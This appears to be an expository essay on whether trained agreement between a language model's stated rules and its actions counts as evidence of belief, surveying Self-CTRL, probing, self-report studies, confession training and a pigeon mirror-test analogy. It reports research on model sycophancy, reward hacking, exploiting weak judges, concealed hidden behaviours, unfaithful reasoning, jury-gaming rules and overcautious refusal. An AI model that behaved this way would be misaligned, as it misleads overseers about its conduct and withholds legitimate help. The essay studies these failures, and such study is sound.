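# Whether trained-in consistency is evidence that a language model has beliefs

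## What it takes to attribute a belief, and why consistency matters

Developers can train a language model so that what it says, about itself or the world, agrees with what it does. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree over whether this consistency is any evidence that the model has beliefs.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. The model replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but it complied when asked for an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers. The researchers then trained the model by rewarding agreement between its stated rules and its responses. One version of the training produced agreement by loosening the rule until it predicted the compliance, and another did so by making the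 model refuse the request.

Perhaps the model now believes something about how it treats such requests. It says so and acts accordingly, and we have little more evidence than that when we attribute beliefs to a human stranger. But the researchers rewarded the model's two outputs for agreeing. People who study animal minds would hesitate here, because they give such agreement most weight when nobody trained it. Agreement between what a system states and what it does is usually called consistency. It is trained-in if a training procedure directly rewarded or supervised it, and spontaneous if it appeared without such training.

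A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), gives the example of a good model that receives "New Orleans is in" and puts a high probability on "Louisiana" and a low one on "banana". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities in many layers, which represent the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read and change all of these numbers, but they often don't know what the numbers encode.

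In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and after each guess, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Fine-tuning is any later training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is usually scored on its own, so, as Pres and colleagues point out, a model can learn to give plausible accounts of its behavior without learning to predict what it will do. Each conversation also starts with no record of earlier ones, so when Llama was asked for the argument, its input did not include the rule it had stated.

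### Three accounts of belief

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions to speak and act. Someone who believes the ice is thin says so when asked, keeps off it and calls the dog back, and the account requires nothing further about what goes on inside them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view like this. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the behavioural part of his condition for models, which is that a model asked directly about a proposition consistently outputs it, or text that fits with it. Schwitzgebel applies only a modified notion to models, "belief\*", which leaves out dispositions to conscious experience. Ward and colleagues tested models on triples such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and counted a model as coherent when it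 affirmed the conclusion after affirming both premises.

They also warn that answers to questions are limited evidence of belief, and the Llama case supports this. A model that stated its rule whenever anyone asked would meet the condition as quoted, but could still do the opposite on request. A dispositionalist who cares about action must also consider whether the model complies with such requests, and by that standard Llama had perhaps half of the pattern before the training.

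Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured a half-pattern of this sort. They had models from four families choose between, say, two drugs graded low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then name the attribute that mattered most. To each model's choices they fitted a logistic regression,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f ,$$

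where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage over B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the choices reveal for that attribute. The fitted weights predicted choices on new problems 80.4% of the time. The attribute that a model named was the one the regression identified as decisive only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models act on stable local priorities and have limited verbal access to them, which they call "superficial belief". Some of the shortfall may lie with the regression, which gets the choice itself wrong about a fifth of the time. The named attributes were not random, at any rate. When the researchers swapped durability for an irrelevant attribute such as packaging symmetry, models almost never named it.

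*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from Goldstein and Lederman's formulation of interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Such prediction is usually harder when a system says one thing and does another, but a liar becomes quite predictable once we add a desire to deceive. We could even predict the untrained Llama fairly well by supposing that it says what a responsible assistant would say and then does what the user wants, in which case the rule it states would not express a belief.

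Smolin and Wilder turned the formulation into a test. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case they used 16 prompts, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then tried to reconstruct all of a model's answers about a case from a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, standing for its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ the formula was

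$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z).$$

Smolin and Wilder deliberately restricted the formula, because a flexible enough function can encode any behaviour in one number, and a good fit would then mean nothing. In highly capable models, a $z$ inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions, and vice versa, with concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 (guessing gives 0.5). Weaker models did much worse. They add that an outright contradiction does not settle whether a model has a belief. A model may give an event a 60% probability and turn down a favourable bet on it, and in some weaker models such answers seem to express one underlying quantity on mismatched scales.

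On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that registers how things are and helps settle what the system says and does. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, draw the corresponding distinction for credences, or degrees of belief. Mentalists take credences to be psychologically real states that help cause behaviour, while behaviourists take them to be formal constructs derived from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe confidence to models mean it in the mentalist sense. For a representationalist, consistency is evidence of a belief, not the belief itself. Llama's stated rule and its refusal could agree because a single state contributes to both, or because training made two unconnected habits match. A system could also have the belief and hide it.

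### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein give the most detailed account of what such an internal state would have to be like. They recommend looking inside models partly because, in 2024, they thought model behaviour provided too little evidence, since a model has no body and cannot collect on a bet. Smolin and Wilder have since learned more from behaviour than that view suggests, but looking inside a model still gives researchers access that no one has with people. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, in this case whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Herrmann and Levinstein judge what the probe finds by four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

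Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. A probe can meet this requirement on some sentences and fail it on others. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored over 80% on common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that the score fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations ("Paris is not the capital of France"). The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

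Coherence requires the readings to obey logic and to survive rewording. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same verdict as "Proust was French and Paris is in France". Coherence here means agreement among a system's beliefs, not between its words and actions. Donald Davidson and David Lewis, the philosophers who developed much of interpretationism, held that a system without some of this agreement has no beliefs to attribute. But coherence alone is not enough, since readings that track "most Westerners believe this" can pass the same checks as readings that track "this is true".

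Uniformity requires a single method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Early evidence leans slightly against it. Marks and Tegmark found that activations separated true from false along different directions for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic criterion that helps whoever is interpreting the model.

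Their last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If a researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side and the model recommends the newspaper instead, that would be good evidence that the model was using the state as a belief.

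Word–deed consistency comes closest to use, because a model that relied on the same state in speaking and acting would tend to show it. But with the probes, accuracy and coherence each turned out to have several possible sources besides belief, and there is no obvious reason why consistency should come only from belief.

### Part of belief, or evidence of it

Discussions of trained-in consistency easily confuse whether consistency is part of what belief is with whether it is evidence of belief. If it is part of what belief is, its origin doesn't matter, just as a traced square is as much a square as any other. But its origin can matter if consistency is evidence of belief, just as a high temperature reading is poor evidence of an infection when taken right after a hot bath.

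If consistency is part of belief, as dispositionalists hold and interpretationists hold more loosely, then training can produce a belief by producing the pattern. What matters is how much of the pattern it produced, and agreement about one category of request is a small piece. If consistency is only evidence, its origin matters directly. The support it lends to belief depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{consistency} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{consistency} \mid \text{no belief})},$$

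and a procedure that rewards consistency as such can be expected to raise the bottom term. Keeling and Street make a related point about self-reports. Models learn to mimic human language by means unlike those that produce it in humans, so there is a possible explanation of a model's reports that does not mention the states it reports, and this may undercut the reports as evidence. They leave open that reports could carry weight under the right conditions. They also separate the existence of credences from their measurement: models might have credences while every current technique gets them wrong. Their own preferred argument infers credences only where these best explain what a model can do, and in 2024 they judged the evidence inconclusive.

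Dispositionalists also face the evidential question, because a test can only sample a disposition. A few dozen cases in which a model's actions match its statements are stronger or weaker evidence about the thousands of situations nobody tested. How the matches came about affects the strength of that evidence, so it matters indirectly to dispositionalists too.

It also matters which model is supposed to have the belief. Consistency measured after training bears mainly on the trained model. The training may have brought out an existing belief, created one, or done neither. In the Llama case, the candidate belief after one version of the training would be that the model goes along with certain requests, and after the other, that it refuses them.

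Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that training can determine whether a language model has beliefs. They start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. After pretraining, the function of a model's internal states is to predict text, and a false representation of the world could serve that function well. So even if those states represent the world, they are not beliefs. Fine-tuning can change this, because human raters may reward answers for being truthful. States that persist because they contribute to truthful answers become defective if they are false, and so can become beliefs.

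If this is right, training a state into a model doesn't count against its being a belief. But the argument depends on what the raters reward. They can judge truth only by what looks true to them, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness, concision and elegance.

### How far words and deeds disagree by default

Without special training, models' descriptions of themselves are poor predictors of their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 fine-tuned models two standard psychological questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-regulation. They then tested the models on tasks adapted from psychology: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of implicit social bias, confidence judgements on factual questions, and moral dilemmas in which a user pushes for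 the opposite answer. The questionnaire profiles were stable, but only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on humans, compared with 50% by chance. One model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, clearly beat chance at 82%. Instructing models to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but barely changed their tendency to give in to the user.

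Broad traits also predict specific acts poorly in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20, so the questionnaire may have been the problem. Much of the same team tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), using questions about the specific behaviour to come, in the style of "when making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". When the questions and task were in one conversation, self-report and behaviour correlated at about 0.40 across three of the four tasks combined, which is within the human range. When they were in separate conversations, the overall correlation vanished or turned negative for 9 of the 11 models. The correlation for yielding to the user fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty about confidence fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. Much of the single-conversation correlation therefore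 seems to come from the model having its own earlier answers in view, which Llama did not have.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) replaced human traits with 300 items about things that models in particular do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times and collected 2,500 samples of their behaviour, and 151 people rated a subset of those samples. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. For guardedness, the tendency to refuse doubtful requests and the trait nearest to the Llama case, it was −0.14, even though raters agreed on that trait most. With only 25 models, the margins of error are wide (−0.49 to 0.16 for guardedness). These comparisons between models show that the ones which call themselves cautious are not reliably the cautious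 ones, but they do not show how often a given model breaks a rule it has stated.

Other work suggests the same. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites five more studies that compare self-report with behaviour, including one that compares the morality models endorse with their moral actions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), every model tested struggled to describe the loss function (roughly, how much weight it gives to different errors) that best explained its own decisions.

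These findings seem inconsistent with the 0.8 to 0.95 that Smolin and Wilder report, most likely because the subject matter differs. Their prompts were about patients, players and experiments, while the studies that find a gap mostly had models describe themselves. In capable models, spontaneous consistency seems fairly common when the topic is the world but rare when it is the model itself. Contreras suggests that fine-tuning leads models to describe themselves as helpful and careful assistants without making those descriptions match their behavior. If so, more ordinary fine-tuning probably wouldn't close the gap, but a procedure that scored self-descriptions and behavior together might.

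## How models are trained to make their statements and actions agree

Pres and colleagues developed Self-CTRL (Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning) to make a model's statements and actions agree, and used it on Llama. It is a form of consistency training, which is any training whose objective scores the agreement between two or more of a model's outputs or internal states. The details of the procedure matter to the question of belief because they determine how a model could raise its score without forming a belief about itself.

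### How Self-CTRL works

Each training example consists of two prompts. One asks about a class of behaviour, such as how the model handles requests that could invoke stereotypes or discrimination. The other is a concrete request of that kind, such as one for an argument against non-western thinkers. The model answers them in separate conversations, so it writes its explanation $y_{\text{meta}}$ and its response $y$ each without seeing the other.

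A consistency function $\phi$ then scores the pair, and the score is high if the explanation correctly predicts the response. Pres and colleagues consider an explanation good if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do, a property known as simulatability. An explanation can meet this standard even if the policy it describes is bad. Their example is a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". An explanation that stated this rule would be perfect by their standard.

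Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y_{\text{meta}}}\big[\phi(y_{\text{meta}}, y)\big],$$

which is the average agreement between the explanations and the responses the model tends to give, with a minus sign in front. Nobody can differentiate a judge's verdict, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. The resulting adjustment has two parts:

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla\log p(y\mid x) + \nabla\log p(y_{\text{meta}}\mid x_{\text{meta}})\big)\,\phi\Big].$$

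Here $x$ is the concrete request, $x_{\text{meta}}$ is the question about the class, and $p$ is the probability the model gives an output. The term with $y$ changes how the model responds to requests, and behaviour training uses only this term. The term with $y_{\text{meta}}$ changes how the model describes itself, and is the only one used in explanation training. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two terms.

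In explanation training on refusals, the model writes eight candidate explanations, and the researchers score each one against a single reference, the model's most probable response. Training then favours the candidates that score above the group's average. Behaviour training swaps the roles, scoring candidate responses against a reference explanation. Both methods use the same score, which does not indicate whether the explanation or the response was at fault. The researchers decide that when they choose which one to train.

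### The coin experiment

Pres and colleagues first tested the method in a setting where they could measure agreement exactly. They invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two tasks. One was to write out 100 flips of a named coin, which counts as the action. The other was to write a short Python function that returns the coin's probability of heads, which counts as the statement.

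Ordinary fine-tuning on examples first taught the model to flip all 100 coins but supplied the correct function for only 50 of them. Explanation training then covered 40 of the other 50 coins and left out the remaining 10.

| Coins | Examples of flips | Correct bias supplied | Explanation training | $R^2$ between stated bias and own flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fully supervised | yes | yes | no | stated correctly from the start |
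| 40 experimental | yes | no | yes | −0.23 before, 0.65 after |
| 10 held-out | yes | no | no | 0.24 before, 0.64 after |

For a run of flips with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, a stated probability $p$ earned

$$\phi = \frac{h\log p + t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

This is largest at $p = h/(h+t)$, so the model scored highest by stating the share of heads in its own flips. The formula does not include the coin's true bias. An extra penalty kept the flips close to what they had been, so the model could raise its score mainly by changing its statement.

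$R^2$ is 1 if every stated bias is exact and 0 if the model does no better than stating the average bias for every coin. Before the training, the model flipped the experimental coins well enough, but its stated biases were less accurate than a constant guess. Afterwards, its statements matched its flips fairly closely. They also matched the true biases better, with $R^2$ rising from −0.40 to 0.60, because the earlier fine-tuning had trained the model to flip the coins according to those biases.

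Nobody had scored the model's statements about the held-out coins. On these coins, training on agreement did about as well as training on the right answers. The Self-CTRL model reached 0.64 against its own flips and 0.63 against the truth. A second model, which Pres and colleagues trained on the correct functions for the other 90 coins, reached 0.62 against its own flips and 0.69 against the truth.

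This is probably the best evidence in the paper that consistency training can do more than make particular outputs match. To describe a held-out coin, the model had to turn something it had learned about flipping that coin into a number. But the researchers tested only ten held-out coins, which differed from the others just in name and bias, and used a single random seed. Two groups with the same supervision started at −0.23 and 0.24, which suggests that such small samples are noisy.

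### The refusal experiment

The discriminatory requests come from the second experiment, which used SpecEval, a set of user requests that stress-test how well models keep to stated principles. Pres and colleagues sorted the principles into ten categories and trained on 756 examples from eight of them. They held out the other two categories, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, entirely, along with two individual principles from the training categories.

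No formula can determine whether a response follows a rule written in English, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the original Llama. Four were instructed to favour a moral framework (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics) and four to reject one. Each juror judged whether the response complied with the stated rule, and $\phi$ was the average probability of a "yes". The jurors should disagree when the rule is vague but all give the same verdict when it is precise.

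The jury gave higher scores after explanation training, behaviour training and an even mixture of the two, including on the held-out categories and principles. The same jury supplied the rewards, so part of the increase could come from the model learning what this jury accepts.

In a more independent test, a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read one of Llama's rules and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse under that rule, and others that it should fulfil. Before the training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, it refused 92% of them and still complied with 99% of the requests that the rule allowed. The refusal rate rose to only 62% with behaviour training, and to 91% with the mixture.

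Behaviour training improved safety more than explanation training or the mixture did. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, it reduced the share that got a harmful answer from 15% to 0.5%, while the mixture reduced it to 3.5%. But behaviour training also made the model refuse about 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The two directions had opposite effects on how much the explanations helped an outsider. Gemini predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, once with Llama's rule in hand and once without it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the normalised gain is

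$$\frac{A_{\text{with rule}} - A_{\text{without rule}}}{1 - A_{\text{without rule}}}.$$

The gain started at −0.09, so the original rules were slightly misleading. Explanation training raised it to 0.81 and behaviour training lowered it to −0.29. It fell after behaviour training because Llama had become easier to predict without the rules, though the rules were no worse at predicting it. Without the rule, Gemini was right 73% of the time about the original model and 78.5% of the time about the behaviour-trained one. Together with the gains, these figures imply that with the rule it was right about 71% and 72% of the time. Pres and colleagues attribute the result to the vagueness of the original rules. They argue that a model that learns to satisfy a vague rule becomes more cautious in general, which an outsider would expect anyway. They add that the trained behaviour may have failed to generalise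 to new requests.

A control casts some doubt on how much the stated rule contributed to behaviour training. In this control, the judge saw only the response and decided whether the model would endorse it. The jury's consistency score was lower than with Self-CTRL (0.61 against 0.77), but the control did slightly better on Gemini's requests. If behaviour changes in much the same way when the rule plays no part in the reward, the change is weak evidence that the rule guides what the model does.

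Explanation training has a different weakness, which is that it can produce rules irrelevant to the request. In one example, a user asks the model to settle a family argument about holiday plans and write a message declaring the matter closed. The original Llama chose a beach holiday in Hawaii, and its rule concerned claims to consciousness and control over devices. After explanation training, the model still offered a decision, but its rule for requests about AI capabilities and human control now prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, methods of suicide and sexual descriptions of minors. All eight jurors called the rule and the response consistent, although they had been told to reject a rule that was irrelevant to the request.

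The new rule may well be true of Llama, but it isn't very informative about the subject. The other published examples also shift towards extreme harms. If they are typical, a good part of the rise from 36% to 92% may have come from rules that named things Llama would have refused all along. Such rules are still somewhat useful because they imply that the model will comply with most milder requests, and this probably helped Gemini with the borderline ones. The original rules had described the model as much more cautious than it was.

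### Trivial solutions

A model can be consistent in trivial ways. A model that refuses every request, and says that it does, is perfectly consistent. So is a model that gives "be safe" as its rule for everything, provided that the judge interprets safety as loosely as the model does. When Pres and colleagues trained models for consistency without precautions, the models often drifted towards such all-purpose rules.

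Several of their design choices exist to prevent this. The question about each category asks for concrete criteria, including what the model will not write, what it will write and under what conditions. The researchers merged overlapping principles so that one general rule would not fit every category. For behaviour training they also added a second reward,

$$r = r_{\text{jury}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{engage}},$$

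where $r_{\text{engage}}$ comes from a judge that marks down refusals the stated rule does not call for. Alongside this, they kept training the model on ordinary instructions so that it would not collapse into blanket refusal. When they trained only one side, they penalised drift on the other.

Pres and colleagues would have preferred jurors that estimated how likely a response was under the rule, as the formula for the coins does. But the estimates varied too little to train on, and it was hard to make jurors apply the rule instead of their own idea of a good response. So the jurors judged only whether the response complied with the rule. That is a weaker standard, because almost any answer to a question about holidays complies with a rule against explaining how to build bombs. The researchers call this the biggest limitation of the set-up.

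They ran into a related problem with Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba that complied with nearly everything in the data. A model needs training examples of both compliance and refusal to learn where its own boundary lies. A vague rule and a precise one fit Qwen's behaviour equally well, so the jury was almost unanimous from the start. The consistency score still went up, but Qwen's rules became only modestly better at predicting its behaviour.

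Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for consistency training in general and discuss such "degenerate fixed points". They recommend training for consistency jointly with an ordinary objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big].$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{L}$ is something to maximise, such as the probability of correct answers or a reward for helpfulness, and $\phi$ can score any group of related outputs. It might check that a model gives the same answer whatever the user seems to want to hear, or that it rejects claims that contradict a fact it has learned. In the paper's example, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the claim that the Meiji era belonged to the feudal period. The learned "fact" is false, since four emperors have followed Meiji, but this doesn't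 affect $\phi$. Any pressure towards truth has to come from $\mathcal{L}$ or from an answer key built into the score. One of the paper's cases, training a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, needs such a key because someone has to know which answers are right.

### Other ways to train agreement

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to mention such influences. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and recorded whether the cue changed the model's choice. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction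 was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say that the cue had influenced its answer. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the original, misleading reasoning less likely.

In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before the training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and cited ordinary moral standards. Afterwards, it reasoned that eating the donut was unacceptable, said it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and again answered "no". Much like explanation training, the method changes how the model explains its deference but doesn't remove the deference. On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator could identify from the reasoning rose from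 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

The improvement carried over to cues that the researchers had kept out of the training. Hase and Potts combined the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one score, which for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. They suspect that trouble with negation is part of the reason. They also tried a more general version in which the simulator had to predict answers to related questions, such as the same question about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers instead of better reasoning. The models seem to have learned to report certain influences rather than to report their reasons in general.

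The statement and the action are also less independent here than in Self-CTRL, because the reasoning comes before the answer in the same text. If the model writes in its reasoning that it will defer to the user, that statement may help cause it to defer.

In a third method, the model makes its statement after it has acted. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to report its own violations. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not lower the model's reward. One prompt required a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model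 labelled its sentences with those numbers even where they were wrong, but admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. The reward model had no list of actual violations to check against. OpenAI suggests that honesty emerged anyway because a true, evidence-backed account is usually easier to produce than a false one that gets past a judge. To support this explanation, its researchers trained a model with weak judges for both its answers and its confessions. The model increasingly exploited the judge of its answers, but its confessions grew more accurate, until it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases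 in which it had not complied. OpenAI presents this work as a small-scale proof of concept.

A confession of this kind may show less about self-knowledge than Self-CTRL's coins do, because the model can reread its answer, and any competent reader could count the words in the letter. Confessing faults that leave no trace in the text, such as deliberately performing below its ability, would be a harder test for the model.

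Other researchers have trained models to report known facts about themselves, without scoring agreement. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, such as adding errors only when fixing someone's spelling. They then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on also worked on models with other hidden behaviours, including some trained not to confess to them. On a benchmark of 56 such models, an automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the add-on, against 53% with the next best tool. Like the comparison model in the coin experiment, the add-on learned from the right answers. This training requires behaviours that someone has implanted and can name, whereas Self-CTRL can start from whatever a model already does.

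### When agreement entrenches a fault

If a training objective rewards consistency, a model can satisfy it by being consistently wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned open models to each have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They trained sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. These models tended to confirm wrong answers too.

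None of the seven methods compared a model's self-description with its behaviour. One selected the answer the model was most confident in from a set of three, another kept only answers that agreed across different formats, and a third had the model revise its own draft. All three then fine-tuned the model on the resulting text. Two other methods trained the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a biasing cue. One of these matched the model's words, and the other, activation consistency training, matched its internal activations.

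Sycophancy fell in only 25% of the 174 runs that started from a sycophantic model. When the model revised its own drafts, for example, the rate of sycophantic answers rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that results from narrow harmful training, fell in 72%. Africa and Mani explain the difference by how stable each fault is. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, so a model that agreed with itself more became more sycophantic. The reward hacks varied greatly between answers, so there was no single pattern to reinforce.

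Their control experiments complicate this explanation. When they fine-tuned models on their own answers without selecting for consistency, reward hacking fell by a comparable amount, so agreement can't explain much of that drop. The same control did not increase sycophancy, but letting an external reward model pick the answers did, which suggests that selection can reinforce sycophancy even when agreement is not the criterion. The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in models without earlier instruction training. It averaged 19.8 points for Llama's base models, while sycophancy barely changed in the versions trained to be assistants.

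Self-CTRL could entrench a fault in a similar way. A sycophantic model would do well under explanation training if it described itself as sycophantic, and a model whose stated principle was to agree with the user would do well under behaviour training if it did agree.

Two answers about a divisor can agree and both be wrong, but a model's description of its own behaviour is true to the extent that it matches that behaviour. Explanation training therefore provides some of the pressure towards truth that Hofweber and colleagues require before an internal state can count as a belief, at least for beliefs about the model's own conduct. Behaviour training instead makes the description true by changing the behaviour it describes, which is more like keeping a resolution than discovering a fact.

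### Model sizes

Pres and colleagues tested Self-CTRL only on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Researchers have applied the other methods to larger models, including gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 Thinking, all from 2025.

Some evidence suggests that larger models learn to describe themselves more readily. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% on held-out cues before counterfactual simulation training, and 61% and 70% respectively afterwards. But a version with 30 billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Shenoy and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained self-reports rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion, while untrained models stayed below 10% at every size.

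Model size may also change which faults consistency training strengthens. In Africa and Mani's exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which it had mostly reduced in smaller models. They ran each of these conditions only once.

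## The view that trained-in consistency is weak evidence

One response to Self-CTRL is that its results are little evidence of belief, because Pres and colleagues rewarded Llama for the agreement they found. Animal psychologists have argued over a similar case for more than forty years, since researchers trained pigeons to pass a test of self-recognition that chimpanzees had passed without training. The test concerned self-awareness rather than belief, but the argument was about how strongly a behavior indicates a mental state when researchers have trained an animal to show that behavior.

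### Three pigeons and a mirror

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported giving chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but they soon used it to look inside their mouths and clean the corners of their eyes. Gallup then anaesthetised them and dabbed odourless dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear. When they woke, they ignored the marks until the mirror returned, then used the reflection to guide their fingers to the dye. Macaques given the same procedure neither explored themselves nor touched the marks, as Anderson and Gallup recount in *Mirror self-recognition* (2015). Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have a concept of themselves.

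Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner doubted that such a concept explained anything. Skinner was a leading behaviourist, one of a group who tried to explain what animals do from their histories of reward and punishment, without reference to a mind. Epstein (1981) describes their experiment in *On Pigeons and People*. They reasoned that Gallup's chimpanzees must have already had two habits before the test, touching their own bodies and using a mirror to locate things. So they taught pigeons each habit separately, which took 10 to 15 hours over ten days.

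The researchers taught the first habit without a mirror. They stuck blue dots on a bird, one at a time, on almost every part of its body that it could see, and gave it food for pecking them. They taught the second habit with a mirror and no dot on the bird. They briefly flashed a blue dot on the chamber wall, and the bird earned food by facing the mirror and then turning to peck the place where the dot had been.

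For the test, the researchers stuck a blue dot on the bird's breast and put a white bib around its neck. The dot was just visible below the bib when the bird stood fully upright, but the bib covered it as soon as the bird bowed its head to look. With the mirror covered, none of the three birds pecked at the dot, so they could probably neither see nor feel it. With the mirror uncovered, the birds approached it and within a few seconds began repeatedly moving their heads down towards the part of the bib that hid the dot. The third bird continued for more than six minutes. The researchers gave no food during the test. The earlier training had rewarded both parts of this behavior but never the two combined, and none of the birds had ever faced a mirror while wearing a dot.

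Gallup later saw the behaviour on film and thought the bird seemed to be searching in vain for a dot in the mirrored space. Epstein (1985), in *On the Columban simulations*, answered that nearly all the dots the birds saw in training had appeared behind them, so a bird looking for one would have turned round, and none did. He added that three independent observers had scored shuffled video clips from periods with and without the mirror. They counted movements towards the dot at about ten times the rate Gallup had reported for chimpanzees.

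In their original report in *Science*, quoted in *Nautilus*'s *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014), Epstein and his colleagues warned readers not to credit the pigeons with self-awareness, and they thought the same caution applied to apes. The chimpanzees had surely touched their eyebrows and ears before, and they had had ten days to find out how a mirror works, so this history might also explain their behaviour. Epstein allowed that some people would conclude that the test was a poor measure of self-concept, and others that pigeons had one too. He and his colleagues preferred to drop "self-concept" as a scientific category because it distracted researchers from finding out what controls the behaviour.

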